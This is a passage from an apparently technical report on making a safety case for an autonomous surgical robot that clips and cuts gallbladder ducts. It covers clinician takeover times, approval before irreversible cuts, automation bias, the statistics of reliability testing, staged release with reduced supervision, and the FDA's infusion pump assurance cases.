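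In one of the FDA's examples, a sensor comes loose while a device is delivering a drug. The device alerts the user and switches to delivering the drug at a predetermined rate, without feedback. It also shows how much drug the patient has received, the history of the vital signs, the reason for the switch and how to fix the problem.

Choosing the predetermined rate takes some care. If the device repeats its last dose, it may repeat a wrong dose caused by the failing sensor. The insulin pump described earlier could return to its basal rate of 1 unit an hour, but a patient with 5 units still active and falling glucose may need no insulin at all for a while. The clinician can see that risk only if the display shows how much insulin is still active.

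Automatic control can also hide a patient's decline. Suppose a patient is bleeding internally, and a device keeps their blood pressure normal by giving more and more of a drug that narrows the blood vessels. The pressure alarm does not sound. When the pump reaches its maximum rate, the pressure collapses, and the clinician takes over a patient who is much sicker than they appeared on the monitor. The FDA therefore recommends that a device warn its user as it approaches its limits, for example when it has run at the maximum rate for longer than expected.

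For the gallbladder device, the entrance criteria are the conditions in its operating envelope. An exit message might read, "Stopped: view of duct lost. Second clip on artery half closed. Grip held." The surgeon can act on that, but with "Error 417" they would have to search through menus while the artery bled.

When a drug-delivery device takes back control, the FDA recommends that it prompt the user for any treatment given in the meantime. A surgeon who takes over from the gallbladder device may place a clip by hand or move the duct, which makes the model's earlier plan obsolete. The device should therefore discard that plan, propose a new one, and get approval again before it continues.

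### How quickly people take over

A fallback mode helps only if the device detects that something is wrong. If the device approaches the wrong duct slowly and smoothly, its monitors may not detect the error, so the surgeon has to notice it. *Performance and Capability Assessment in Surgical Subtask Automation* assigns this task to the surgeon at level 2 autonomy, which is the gallbladder device's level. From level 3 upwards, the robot has to recognise the unexpected event and either resolve it or request a handover.

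*Early Failure Detection in Autonomous Surgical Soft-Tissue Manipulation via Uncertainty Quantification* (2025) points out that relying on the surgeon to step in is demanding, because the surgeon has to watch continuously and predict what the robot will do next. Prediction is especially hard with a vision-language-action (VLA) model that can respond to the same image with different movements. The robot could instead ask for help when it is uncertain, but most earlier research on this used simulated tasks and simulated supervisors.

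Few studies have measured people taking over from surgical robots. The closest experiment used a surgical console to drive a simulated car. Levendovics, Drexler and colleagues (2025), in *Quantitative Analysis of Situation Awareness During Autonomous Vehicle Handover*, fitted a da Vinci console with a steering wheel and pedals. Fifteen licensed drivers kept their heads out of the console and typed a text message while the car drove itself for 40 to 60 seconds. An alarm then sounded 3 seconds before the car would reach a pedestrian, who had stepped into the road in half the scenarios and was on the pavement in the rest.

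The drivers took an average of 2.7 seconds to touch the controls in runs without a collision and 2.8 seconds in runs with one, which left them about a quarter of a second to avoid the pedestrian. Most of the collisions were with the kerb, so a hurried correction can itself cause an accident. Similarly, a surgeon who grabs the controls and pulls could tear a duct that the instrument was only touching.

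Neither practice over four scenarios nor driving experience made the drivers faster at taking over. Levendovics and colleagues also scored the drivers' understanding of the situation with questions after each scenario, and it improved. In the last two scenarios, drivers who understood more had fewer collisions, while takeover time showed no relation to collisions. This evidence is only suggestive, because the study had 15 people and found no significant link between understanding and collisions across all four scenarios. It is still a good reason to test whether surgeons understand what they are taking over, as well as how fast they react.

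A warning can also come too late for anyone to use. *Research on Takeover Safety of Intelligent Vehicles Based on Accident Scenarios* cites a similar average reaction time of 2.72 seconds, but in its tests of two real cars, the warnings came only 0.56 and 0.47 seconds before the car left its lane. People may take far longer when there is no emergency. Levendovics and colleagues cite a range of 1.9 to 25.7 seconds for planned takeovers, so a safe state that lasts only five seconds would be too short for some users.

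None of these times can be applied directly to surgery. A surgeon watching the screen should react faster than a driver who is typing, but the surgeon has a harder judgement to make, because the wrong duct may look just like the right one, whereas a pedestrian in the road is obviously a danger.

### The time budget for a wrong movement

At full speed, the gallbladder device's instrument tip crosses the 2-millimetre margin around the common bile duct in 0.4 seconds. Braking takes up 0.35 millimetres of that margin. The tip covers the other 1.65 millimetres in 0.33 seconds, so the surgeon has 0.33 seconds to see the error and press the stop control.

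A person who is waiting for a light to flash needs about 0.2 seconds just to press a button. Recognising a wrong movement takes longer. The following times are assumptions, and fairly generous ones:

| Step | Time | Distance at 5 mm/s |
|---|---|---|
| The camera image reaches the screen | 0.1 s | 0.5 mm |
| The surgeon notices the wrong movement | 0.5 s | 2.5 mm |
| The surgeon decides to stop it | 0.3 s | 1.5 mm |
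| The surgeon presses the pedal | 0.3 s | 1.5 mm |
| The device reacts and brakes | 0.12 s | 0.35 mm |
| Total | 1.32 s | 6.35 mm |

The tip travels more than three times the margin before it stops. With these reaction times, the surgeon could protect the duct only if the tip moved at no more than 1.6 millimetres a second. With the drivers' 2.7 seconds, the limit would be about 0.7 millimetres a second.

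Slower movement near the ducts helps but does not solve the problem. The surgeon's intervention matters most when the image analysis has swapped the two ducts, because the safety filter cannot then help. The surgeon may realise the mistake only as the scissors begin to close, and if the blades meet in half a second, the cut is complete before the surgeon has decided to stop it.

A safety case that relies on "a surgeon watches throughout and can stop the device" therefore needs evidence that the surgeon can stop it in time. If the instructions for a closed-loop device tell the user to recognise an unsafe condition and intervene, the FDA asks the maker for test results showing that this adequately controls the risk. The gallbladder device would fail such a test for the cut itself.

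### What happens to people who watch

The time budget assumes an attentive surgeon, but automation can reduce attention. The FDA's guidance distinguishes three effects. Automation bias is the tendency to believe the device without checking. Complacency means monitoring the device less often or less carefully because it seems reliable. Loss of situational awareness means knowing less about the state of the patient or the device because the device now makes and carries out the decisions.

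Surgeons have encountered a mild version of this with drills that stop automatically near critical structures. In one study, fourteen medical students and newly qualified doctors removed infected bone from behind the ear of an artificial skull, once with such a drill and once without. The automatic stop reduced injuries and physical strain. But it also slowed the operation and made participants less aware of their situation, as measured by questions such as how far the drill was from nearby structures. These drawbacks may have come largely from that particular system's design. The participants were still doing the drilling themselves, so a surgeon who only watches could lose track more easily.

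Experience does not necessarily make people intervene sooner. In *Influence of Operator Expertise on Robot Supervision and Intervention* (2026), novices, intermediate users and experienced users supervised a robot that ran into trouble in four scenarios. Novices waited for clear signs, such as the robot stalling or coming close to an obstacle, while people who knew the robot tended to give it more time to recover on its own. Waiting is sensible when a robot is stuck near a wall, but a surgeon who has watched the gallbladder device correct itself many times may also learn to wait, and so intervene only after the device has started a wrong cut.

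A robot that corrects itself about six times per operation, as SRT-H did, would be useless if the surgeon stopped it at every false start. The surgeon has about a third of a second to judge whether the model will correct a clumsy movement.

### Approval before the irreversible step

Since the surgeon cannot reliably interrupt a cut, the device should require the surgeon's approval before starting one. It stops with the open blades around the tube, shows the surgeon the planned cut, and waits. Because the decision no longer depends on reaction time, the surgeon can take ten seconds or two minutes, change the camera angle, or ask a colleague.

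The gallbladder device asks for two approvals, and the one before cutting matters more because nobody can undo a cut. A surgeon can usually remove a clip from the wrong duct, although it may have damaged the tissue. An approval should also expire if the tissue moves noticeably or several seconds pass, because the picture the surgeon approved no longer matches the patient. The device should then ask again.

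The surgeon has time to judge the anatomy before approving a target, but the approval covers only that choice. If the duct moves after approval, or the instrument slips, automatic limits in conventional software have to respond, because only they are fast enough.

Approving can become a habit, which weakens this arrangement. Suppose a surgeon uses the device for 100 operations a year and it proposes the wrong tube in 1% of them. The surgeon gives about 200 approvals a year and sees a wrong proposal in about one operation. After a few months of correct proposals, the surgeon may press "approve" with little thought. This habit could raise the share of wrong proposals the surgeon misses from a tenth to a half, as misleading anatomy did in the earlier calculation, and injuries would again rise fivefold.

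Adding more approvals would probably make this worse, because most of them would concern harmless movements. It is better to have the surgeon commit to an answer before seeing the model's. In the gallbladder device, the surgeon marks the cystic duct and artery on the image before the device shows where it would place the clips. If the proposed placement conflicts with the surgeon's marks, the software blocks the movement. The surgeon no longer has to spot an error in a plausible picture, and a habit of agreeing with the model does less harm.

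The software must keep track of the marks as the tissue moves, or a mark may end up on the wrong tube. More seriously, the same misleading view may lead both the surgeon and the model to pick the wrong tube, so the device still needs the separate check with fluorescent dye.

### Testing the takeover

The maker has to measure how surgeons respond to wrong proposals and sudden stops. In a simulator, surgeons with normal training could perform several routine operations in which the device works well. Then, without warning, the device proposes clipping the common bile duct, loses its camera image with a clip half closed, or stops for no good reason. The maker records whether the surgeons notice, how long they take to respond correctly, and whether they can say what the instrument is holding.

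The length of the test series affects the results, because surgeons who expect a fault in a one-hour test will be more alert than surgeons on their three-hundredth operation with the device. The FDA warns that simulated use may not reveal errors that automation causes, so testing in real clinical use may be necessary. It also recommends that clinical studies record what users do when faults occur and the device enters a fallback mode. But nobody could ethically plant a wrong-duct proposal in a real operation, so the most important measurement, how often surgeons catch one, has to come from simulation.

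That number will be uncertain. If 30 surgeons each face one wrong proposal and three miss it, the measured miss rate is 10%, but the true rate could plausibly be between 2% and 27%. With a wrong proposal in 1% of operations, the injury rate would be between 0.02% and 0.27%. The upper figure would be nearly the whole reference rate of 0.3%, which must also cover injuries during the surgeon's own part of the operation.

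Training can use the same simulator. The FDA suggests letting trainees experience complacency, failed automation and missing alerts during practice, to help them learn to think critically about the device. Surgeons who have approved a wrong cut in a simulator may check later proposals more carefully, but the maker would have to test how long the effect lasts.

### Keeping the skill to take over

A surgeon who takes over must still be able to clip and cut by hand, but gets less practice when the device usually does this work. If a surgeon has 100 operations a year that are suitable for the device and takes over in five, the surgeon clips by hand five times instead of 100. Those five are likely to be the hardest because they are the ones the device could not complete.

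There is little direct evidence of how much skill surgeons would lose. In a training experiment with the self-stopping drill, 21 medical students learned the ear operation with or without the automatic stop, and the skills they acquired did not differ significantly. In a survey of 213 German surgeons about navigation systems, skill loss appeared as a possible risk only for inexperienced surgeons. Both results are mildly reassuring, but in each case the surgeon still did the work by hand, so they provide little evidence about a device that does the work itself.

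Inexperienced surgeons may also need to take over more often. With the autonomous camera system in *An Expertise Transfer Framework For Autonomous Surgical Assistance*, a surgeon with 27 years of experience completed an operation in 16.2 minutes without taking over the camera. A surgeon with five years of experience took 35.4 minutes and had to take over four times. The comparison covers only one operation by each surgeon, so chance or the patient could explain the difference.

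The gallbladder device's operating envelope offers some protection against surgeons losing their manual skills, because they would still operate by hand on inflamed gallbladders. But the device would take over the easier cases, on which trainees learn. A hospital could require every surgeon to clip by hand in, say, one suitable operation in five, and require trainees to reach a set standard before they use the device.

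### Who is in charge

At every moment, exactly one of the model, the fallback controller and the surgeon should control the instrument, and the display should show which. The surgeon can take control at any time, and the model never takes it back without a new command. If the device requests a takeover and nobody responds, the fallback controller keeps the instrument in its safe state and the alarm continues.

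Transferring control can make the instrument's tip jump if the robot immediately connects the surgeon's hand controls to the instrument. The controls stayed still while the model moved the instrument, so their positions no longer match. The device should first align the controls with the instrument, or respond only to movements the surgeon makes after the transfer. The instrument's grip must not loosen during this process.

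Sometimes the surgeon cannot take over through the robot. *When seconds matter*, a review of emergency robotic surgery, describes failures, such as lost communication between the console and the robot, that may force the team to switch to another technique or end the procedure. It recommends that teams have fixed procedures for such failures and practice in simulations. For the gallbladder device, someone at the bedside needs a mechanical way to open the jaws if they lose power, and must know whether opening them will restart the bleeding.

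In *Patients' perceptions of ethical issues in semi-autonomous robot-assisted surgery*, all the participants expected the surgeon to be physically present, even if the robot performed the surgical actions. They also wanted to know whether the surgeon or the robot was carrying out each step. A consent form for the gallbladder device could state that the device places the clips and makes the cuts, and that the surgeon approves both.

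Legal responsibility is less settled. A debate at the Hamlyn Symposium's *The role and risks of AI in the future of surgical robotics* was about whether it should fall on the surgeon as the last human in the loop, the hospital, the model's developer or the hardware maker. *On Healthcare Robots* (2021) argues that the answer depends on the surgeon's exact role, which the device's records can help to establish. The FDA recommends logging every change of mode and every intervention by a clinician. The gallbladder device should also log what the surgeon saw at each approval and for how long. It is fair to ask why a surgeon approved a cut if the log shows they had a clear view, ample time and a correctly labelled image, but they had no real chance to prevent an injury if it shows that the device handed over control a third of a second beforehand.

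## How much testing a safety claim needs

Hard limits, approvals and safe states should all make a bile duct injury less likely. The safety case also has to state how likely an injury still is, and the main way to find out is to run the device many times and count the injuries.

### What a clean run shows

Suppose the device injures a patient with probability *p* in each operation. The chance of *n* operations in a row without an injury is (1 − *p*)ⁿ. If *p* is so high that a clean run would happen less than 5% of the time, a clean run is good evidence against it. The highest rate that *n* clean operations leave open therefore satisfies

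(1 − *p*)ⁿ = 0.05, which gives *p* = 1 − 0.05^(1/*n*).

For large *n* this is close to 3/*n*. *Estimating the chances of something that hasn’t happened yet* (Cook, 2010) shows this by taking logarithms. The natural logarithm of 0.05 is about −3, and that of 1 − *p* is about −*p* when *p* is small. *Probability of adverse events that have not yet occurred* recommends this "rule of three" to surgeons in particular, so that they do not assume a technique is safe just because nothing has gone wrong yet.

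| Clean trials | Highest rate left open (95% confidence) | 3/*n* |
|---|---|---|
| 8 | 31% | 37.5% |
| 100 | 2.95% | 3% |
| 1,000 | 0.30% | 0.3% |
| 3,000 | 0.10% | 0.1% |
| 30,000 | 0.01% | 0.01% |

SRT-H's eight successes on eight pig gallbladders are thus compatible with a failure rate of up to 31%. The gallbladder device would need 998 operations without a bile duct injury to show a rate below the 0.3% reference. If the maker assigns a third of that rate to clipping and cutting and leaves the rest for the surgeon's part, the target becomes 0.1%, which would take about 3,000 such operations. Showing a rate below 1 in 10,000 would take about 30,000.

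A test that allows no injuries also fails many good devices. If a device's true injury rate is 0.1%, it has only a 37% chance of completing 998 operations without an injury. The maker can allow one injury and run about 1,580 operations, or allow two and run about 2,100, and make the same claim. It has to choose how many injuries to allow before the trial starts, because a maker that extends the trial after each injury will eventually reach a total that looks acceptable.

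By the same method, the 198 correct clips out of 200 are consistent with a true miss rate as high as 3.1% per clip. At that rate, with six clips per operation, a clip would be misplaced in about one operation in six, compared with one in 17 at the measured rate of 1%.

### Comparing the device with surgeons

A trial with no injuries can show that the injury rate is below 0.3%, but 0.3% may be the wrong comparison for the patients in the trial. Mullens and colleagues found that the injury rate with ordinary keyhole surgery was 0.15% among low-risk patients and 0.33% among high-risk ones. If the maker tested the device only on low-risk patients and it doubled their risk, their injury rate would be 0.30%, which would appear to match the reference.

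A randomised trial avoids this problem by assigning similar patients to the device or to a surgeon. To detect a doubling from 0.3% to 0.6%, with an 80% chance of success and a 5% risk of a false alarm in a one-sided test, each group needs

*n* = (1.645 + 0.842)² × (0.003 × 0.997 + 0.006 × 0.994) / 0.003².

The first bracket comes from the two error rates and squares to 6.18. The second is the random variation in the two groups, 0.008955. Dividing the product of 6.18 and 0.008955 by 0.000009 gives about 6,150 patients per group, or 12,300 in all. The expected number of injuries is about 18 in one group and 37 in the other. The more usual two-sided test needs about 7,800 patients per group. With either test, the trial has a one-in-five chance of missing a real doubling of the injury rate.

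Few device trials are that large, so differences of this kind tend to show up in records after a technique has spread. *Comparative Safety of Robotic-Assisted vs Laparoscopic Cholecystectomy* compared 25,084 robotic gallbladder removals with 1,001,004 keyhole ones and found injuries needing repair in 0.7% of the robotic operations and 0.2% of the keyhole ones. By the formula above, a randomised trial with about 2,200 patients per group could have detected a difference that large. Records can't fully separate the robot's effect from the effects of which surgeons chose it and which patients they chose it for.

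### Older results on very high reliability

Aircraft engineers faced a much harder version of this problem decades ago, because civil aviation required fewer than one catastrophic failure in a billion hours. In *The Infeasibility of Experimental Quantification of Life-Critical Software Reliability*, Butler and Finelli (1991) calculated how long it would take to test a system with a one-in-a-billion chance of failing during a ten-hour flight. On average, the first failure would take over a million years to appear with one copy on test, and 114 years with 10,000 copies.

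They also ruled out two shortcuts. One was to fix each fault as it appeared and extrapolate the improvement. For one small program, they estimated that engineers would have to remove about 17 faults, and that finding the last would take 42 years even if tests ran 1,000 times faster than real use. The other was to run three separately written versions and let them vote. If each version fails once in a million runs and the system runs once a second, the risk of system failure is about 1 in 100 million per hour if the versions fail independently, but could be as high as 1 in 100 if they fail on the same inputs. Engineers could find out which figure is right only by running a test as long as the one they hoped to avoid. A device maker that multiplies the model's error rate by a monitor's miss rate also assumes, without proof, that the two fail independently.

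Littlewood and Strigini (1993), in *Validation of Ultra-High Dependability for Software-based Systems*, reached a similar conclusion by asking what a clean run predicts. For an observer with no prior knowledge, the chance that a system which has run for a time *t*₀ without failure will run for a further time *t* is

*t*₀ / (*t*₀ + *t*).

After 1,000 operations without a failure, the gallbladder device would have a 91% chance of completing the next 100 without one, but only a 50% chance of completing the next 1,000 without one.

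Despite these results, testing could still support a safety claim for surgery, because an injury rate of 0.3% per operation is a far easier target than one failure in a billion hours. In *Validation of ultra-high dependability…*, Littlewood and Strigini (2011) complained that others had wrongly credited them with a fixed numerical limit on what testing can show. The limit varies with the system and with how much evidence its makers can afford to gather. In 1993 they had suggested that a moderately dependable surgical robot would often reduce risk, because surgeons are quite prone to failure. Gallbladder removal leaves little room for such an improvement, since the reference injury rate is already low.

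### Where the arithmetic breaks down

All the numbers above assume that each operation is an independent trial of the same device on typical patients, and that the records include every failure. None of these assumptions holds exactly in practice.

Operations by the same surgeon resemble each other, as do operations at the same hospital. Suppose ten surgeons each perform 100 operations, and outcomes for the same surgeon have a correlation of just 0.01. The standard correction divides the total by 1 + 99 × 0.01, or 1.99, so the 1,000 operations carry about as much information as 500 independent ones. Salako and Zhao (2022), in *Demonstrating Software Reliability using Possibly Correlated Tests*, found that in some scenarios a run with no failures should give less confidence than a run with a few. This can happen because an unbroken run of successes may be a sign that the tests are strongly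 correlated.

The model also has to stay the same. If the maker retrains it every 300 operations, no version ever collects the 998 clean ones. Littlewood and Strigini pointed out that a repair can introduce a new fault of any size, and that only a long clean run after the repair can rule this out. *The Impact of Operational-Data Fidelity when Assessing Safety-Critical Autonomous-Vehicle Software* (Salako and Muhammad, 2026) cites methods that carry over some evidence from an earlier version if there is reason to believe the change was an improvement. For a retrained network, that reason has to come from more tests. Surgeons change too, because those in the trial will get better with the robot as they use it, and those who buy the device later will start as beginners.

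Test patients should have the same mix of difficulties as future patients. A trial of planned operations at centres with expert surgeons supports a claim only about such operations at those centres. If the operating envelope is later widened, the earlier count of test cases does not cover the added conditions.

Surgeons' corrections of the model's mistakes are the easiest of these problems to overlook. If the model proposes the wrong tube in 1% of operations and surgeons always catch it, 1,000 operations produce no injuries and about ten near misses. The lack of injuries supports a safety claim about the model with an alert surgeon, but not about the model alone or with a surgeon who has stopped paying attention. Testing therefore has to count logged rejections and stops as well as injuries.

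It is hard to judge whether a stop should count as a failure, though. Salako and Muhammad give the example of a self-driving car that brakes and comes to no harm, which does not show that braking was necessary. Someone has to reconstruct from the recorded data what would have happened otherwise, and the answer depends on the model used for the reconstruction. A surgeon who stops a device like SRT-H will often interrupt a movement that the device was about to correct. Counting every stop as a failure overstates the failure rate, but that is safer than understating it.

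### Simulated operations

Conventional simulators could run 30,000 trials, but they model soft tissue poorly. A video world model learns from recordings instead. It takes an image and the robot's next movements and generates the video frames that should follow. The controller then chooses its next movements from the last generated frame, the world model generates more frames, and this repeats until the task ends.

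*Cosmos-Surg-dVRK* tested how well such a model predicts real results. The researchers took three VLAs, each at two stages of training, and ran them ten times on each of four suturing tasks with a real robot, then started simulated runs from the same first images. The correlation between simulated and real success rates was 0.718 when people judged the simulated videos and 0.756 when a second network did, so simulated rates accounted for a little over half of the variation in real ones. Agreement was best for tying knots (0.84, judged by people) and worst for passing a needle between grippers (0.47).

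The simulated success rates were also an average of 14 percentage points too high. In some videos, a needle jumped into a gripper that was not aligned with it. A version of the world model trained only on recordings of successful attempts gave rates 32.5 points too high, presumably because its training data included few failed grasps.

The researchers also ran nine trials of three clipping and cutting tasks on pig gallbladders. SRT-H succeeded in seven trials on the real robot and eight in simulation. This is encouraging, but nine trials can't show much about how well the simulator matches the real robot. The gallbladder recordings contained successes and recoveries but no outright failures, the same gap that made the suturing simulator overestimate success so much. The gallbladder simulator did produce runs in which the scissors missed the duct or cut the wrong tube, so it can at least represent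 the worst error.

The maker can use a simulator of this quality to choose between two versions of the model and to find scenes worth a real test. It can't support a claim that the injury rate is below 0.3%, because its error of 14 percentage points is nearly 50 times that rate, and a million more simulated runs would not shrink the error. Littlewood and Strigini made the general point in 2011 that more computing can supply enough trials but leaves doubt about the simulator and whatever judges the outcomes.

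### Tissue and live animals

Tests on real tissue avoid the simulator's errors but are slow. *Cosmos-Surg-dVRK* explains that someone has to calibrate the robot and cameras, reset the scene by hand after every run, and do the runs one after another because few robots are available. If each run takes half an hour, 1,000 runs would take one robot 500 hours, or about three months of working days, and 30,000 runs would take more than seven years.

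A thousand runs on tissue are practical, and they are good evidence that clips close fully, the jaws do not slip, and the force stays within its limit. They are weaker evidence that the model can recognise a human cystic duct. Tests on live animals add bleeding and breathing, but they use very few animals. The learned controller that removed rabbits' appendixes succeeded in all three animals in which it took control, a result consistent with a failure rate of up to 63%. Nobody could justify using 1,000 live animals to bring that figure down to 0.3%. A few animals are better used to find out whether bleeding or movement causes a kind of failure that did not occur on the bench.

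### Looking for failures on purpose

Random testing mostly covers easy patients. Suppose fat hides the junction of the ducts in 2% of patients, and the model proposes the wrong tube in 10% of those. These patients alone add 0.2 percentage points to the overall rate of wrong proposals. A random sample of 1,000 patients would include about 20 of them, with perhaps two wrong proposals among them, which is too few for a useful estimate.

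The maker could instead collect 500 recordings with a hidden junction. If 50 of the model's proposals were wrong, as expected, its estimated error rate on such scenes would be 10%, give or take 2.6 points. Multiplying that rate by 2% gives a contribution of between 0.15 and 0.25 points. A random sample would need about 28,000 patients to match that precision. Statisticians call the targeted approach importance sampling, and Salako and Muhammad note that developers of self-driving cars already use it to find rare dangers faster.

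The saving depends on the 2% figure being right. If fat hides the junction in 4% of patients, the contribution doubles, and the 500 recordings would not reveal it. The method also misses difficulties that nobody thought to collect. Searching for failures without weighting them by how often they occur cannot produce a failure rate, which is why Littlewood and Strigini regarded stress tests as a way to debug software and not to measure its reliability. A deliberate search is still probably the most useful testing for the effort, because the maker can fix or exclude each failure it finds before a patient encounters it.

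### Starting from prior confidence

The maker knows a good deal about the device by the time it reaches patients, but the rule of three uses none of that knowledge. Bayesian statistics can include earlier evidence by starting from a prior, which assigns a probability to each possible injury rate. However, few people could defend a complete prior, and an optimistic one can produce almost any answer.

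Conservative Bayesian inference asks for less. The assessor makes one statement, such as "I am 90% confident that the injury rate is at most 0.1%", and the method finds the prior that fits the statement but gives the least support to the claim. Let *a* be the assessor's confidence, *ε* the rate it refers to, and *b* the higher rate that the safety case has to rule out. In the worst case, a good device has a rate of exactly *ε*, the good rate least likely to give a clean run. A bad device has a rate just above *b*, the bad rate most likely to give one. After *n* clean operations, the confidence that the rate is no higher than *b* is then at least

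*a*(1 − *ε*)ⁿ / [*a*(1 − *ε*)ⁿ + (1 − *a*)(1 − *b*)ⁿ].

For the gallbladder device, with *ε* = 0.1% and *b* = 0.3%, the number of clean operations needed for 95% confidence depends heavily on the starting point:

| Prior confidence that the rate is at most 0.1% | Clean operations needed |
|---|---|
| 50% | 1,470 |
| 70% | 1,047 |
| 80% | 778 |
| 90% | 373 |

An assessor who starts out 90% confident needs little more than a third of the 998 operations that the rule of three requires, while one who starts at 50% needs about 50% more than the rule requires. Any reduction in testing therefore comes entirely from the earlier evidence. Starting at 90% would be hard to defend for the first device of its kind, using a foundation model whose training the maker knows little about. Salako and Zhao add that testing is futile if the assessor starts with too little confidence, because even favourable results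 will eventually lower that confidence.

One injury sharply lowers the guaranteed confidence. Suppose the assessor can also rule out any injury rate below 1 in 10,000. If the device completes 373 clean operations and injures the next patient, the guaranteed confidence drops from 95% to 47%, and it takes about 1,060 more clean operations to restore it to 95%. Without that lower limit on the rate, confidence falls to zero and never recovers, because a good device might then be one that almost never fails, and such a device would be very unlikely to have injured anyone.

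The type of failure also matters. Salako and Muhammad modelled a safety monitor that can either raise a false alarm or miss a danger. Under one set of prior beliefs, an assessor who knew only that the monitor had failed could regain confidence in it, but one who knew which kind of failure had occurred never could. Records that omit the type of failure can therefore make a system look safer than it is, even to a cautious assessor. The gallbladder device should record a refusal to clip the correct tube separately from a proposal to clip the wrong one.

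### Silent running beside surgeons

The cheapest way to test the model on thousands of real patients is silent running, which the FDA calls "shadow deployment". The model only records where it would have placed each clip, so its movements pose no risk to patients. If ten hospitals each remove 500 gallbladders a year, the maker gets data from 5,000 operations annually.

If the model proposes the wrong tube in 1% of scenes, a maker that tests it on 5,000 scenes will see about 50 wrong proposals and know the rate to within about 0.3 percentage points. Those 50 scenes are more useful than the rate itself, because the maker needs real mistakes to measure how often a monitor catches them and how often a surgeon misses them.

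Scoring the proposals by whether they match the surgeon's decisions would count the model as right when it agreed with a surgeon's error, such as mistaking the common bile duct for the cystic duct. At the reference rate, about 15 of the 5,000 patients will suffer a bile duct injury, so reviewers have to follow the patients for long enough to learn of injuries, and judge those operations separately. Silent running also does not test how the model handles tissue.

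### Loosening supervision in stages

At some point the device has to operate on people. A staged release begins with close supervision and relaxes it as results come in. Utah is trying this with software that prescribes drugs. Bruce (2026), in *Utah approves 1st AI pilot to issue initial prescriptions*, an article in Becker's Hospital Review, reports that the state has let the company Nolla Health's AI issue first prescriptions for acne, with three stages of physician review. ASCO AI in Oncology's *Utah Pilot Tests AI-Issued Initial Prescriptions* (2026) gives the schedule:

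- For the first 100 patients, a physician approves each prescription before the patient receives it.
- For the next stage, of 500 patients, the AI prescribes by itself and a physician reviews the prescriptions daily.
- After that, a physician reviews a sample every week until the pilot ends in October 2027.

By the rule of three, if 100 patients are treated without serious harm, we can say with 95% confidence only that the rate of serious harm is below about 3%. With 600 patients, that limit falls to 0.5%. This evidence may be good enough for an AI that picks creams from an approved list, but it would be far too weak for one that cuts ducts.

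The schedule as reported specifies numbers of patients but no pass mark. Another Utah pilot, in which the company Legion's AI renews psychiatric prescriptions, has one. According to the Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy, physicians have to agree with more than 98% of the first 250 decisions and more than 99% of the next 1,000 before review drops to monthly samples. Even an AI that passes these thresholds could have a true disagreement rate above 2% or 1%. It can pass the first with four disagreements, which is consistent with a true rate of 3.6%, and the second with nine, which is consistent with about 1.6%. Disagreement doesn't always mean harm, though, and physicians can be wrong.

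Relaxing human review in stages has met resistance. Utah's earliest pilot, run by the company Doctronic, renews prescriptions for 192 drugs, with physicians reviewing the first 250 patients in real time and the next 1,000 afterwards, according to Stanford Health Policy's *Utah Steps into Autonomous AI Medicine with Prescription Renewal Pilot Program*. In April 2026, 11 of the 14 members of the state's medical board called for the pilot's suspension. The Utah Department of Commerce refused in *DOPL and OAIP Response to Board Concerns with Doctronic AI Regulatory Mitigation* (2026), saying that a physician was still approving every renewal. That defence applies only to the first stage, and in its *Letter to Utah Office of AI Policy* (2026), Public Citizen objects to the later stages, in which review becomes occasional. In the *Doctronic AI Regulatory Mitigation Agreement*, the Utah Office of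 Artificial Intelligence Policy reported no serious incidents after about three months but said it was too early for firm conclusions.

Surgery can't copy this schedule directly. A physician who reviews yesterday's prescriptions can tell a patient to stop using a cream, but a review of yesterday's cut comes too late. The surgeon's approval before each cut therefore has to stay in every stage, and what the maker can relax is the supervision around it:

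| Stage | Extra supervision | Operations | Highest injury rate left open by a clean stage |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | A second surgeon watches, and reviewers check each recording before the next operation | 100 | 3% |
| 2 | Reviewers check every recording within a day | 900 | 0.33% |
| 3 | Reviewers check all rejected proposals and a random sample of the rest | 2,000 | 0.15% |

The first stage is mainly meant to limit harm. A device with an injury rate of 1% would have a 37% chance of completing it without an injury, but almost no chance of completing the second stage as well. Without stages, 1,000 uses of that device would cause ten injuries on average. If the maker stops at the first injury, there should be one, plus any that have not yet been detected. The maker should therefore wait several weeks between stages for late injuries to appear.

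Self-driving car researchers have combined staged release with conservative Bayesian inference in a method called "confidence bootstrapping". Each stage is only as long as the evidence so far can support, and a stage without failures justifies a longer one. The calculation needs a worst-case chance that the next stage will pass without a failure. Salako and Muhammad (2025) describe the method and derive this chance in *Conservative Software Reliability Assessments Using Collections of Bayesian Inference Problems*.

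The table counts each stage separately because the supervision is part of what each stage tests. A clean record with a second surgeon in the room does not show that one surgeon would have caught the same errors. But the model makes its proposals before anyone can intervene, so the maker can add up the wrong ones across all three stages and the silent running before them, as long as the model and the mix of patients stay the same.

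## Which safety-case methods fit a general-purpose learned controller

The maker of the gallbladder device now has test counts, proofs about speed and distance, and measurements of how surgeons take over. A safety case has to combine these into one argument. There are several published methods for doing this, but most suit systems whose workings engineers understand, or networks trained for a single job. Before choosing one, the maker can learn from what happened when the FDA asked a whole industry for safety cases.

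### Safety cases for infusion pumps

An infusion pump delivers fluid, such as a drug or liquid food, into a patient at a controlled rate. FDA's *White Paper* (2010) reports that from 2005 through 2009 the agency received about 56,000 adverse event reports about these pumps, and companies carried out 87 recalls. One pump sometimes registered one press of the zero key as two, which could turn a dose of 10 into 100. Some pumps' screens left it unclear whether to enter a patient's weight in pounds or kilograms. The FDA had been responding case by case, but similar design faults kept appearing in pumps from different manufacturers.

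The FDA's 2014 guidance on infusion pumps, first drafted in 2010, recommends that makers organise their 510(k) submissions as a "safety assurance case". The maker claims that the pump is adequately safe for its users and conditions of use, then argues that it has dealt with the causes of four hazards: delivery errors, the wrong drug, contamination and physical injury. The FDA also recommends a separate argument that the hazard analysis is complete, and a reason for each acceptance criterion. FDA reviewers compare the arguments with problem reports from pumps in use. The guidance covers insulin pumps, so a company that used a foundation model to control one could face the same request if the pump stayed in class II.

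The first assurance cases for infusion pumps were "not particularly successful", according to *Early Infusion Pump "Assurance" Cases Inadequate, CDRH Branch Chief Says* (Informa Pharma Intelligence, 2010). The head of the FDA branch that reviewed the pumps also said that preparing the cases was delaying submissions (*Assurance Cases Are Slowing Down Infusion Pump Submissions, Branch Chief Says*, The Gray Sheet).

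The FDA ran a pilot with 30 submissions from April 2010 to August 2012. The FDA's *Infusion Pump Improvement Initiative* reports that makers took longer to answer the FDA's questions, but more pumps received clearance, fewer makers withdrew, and the FDA's review time did not change significantly. These results are encouraging for the review process, but they don't show whether patients were safer.

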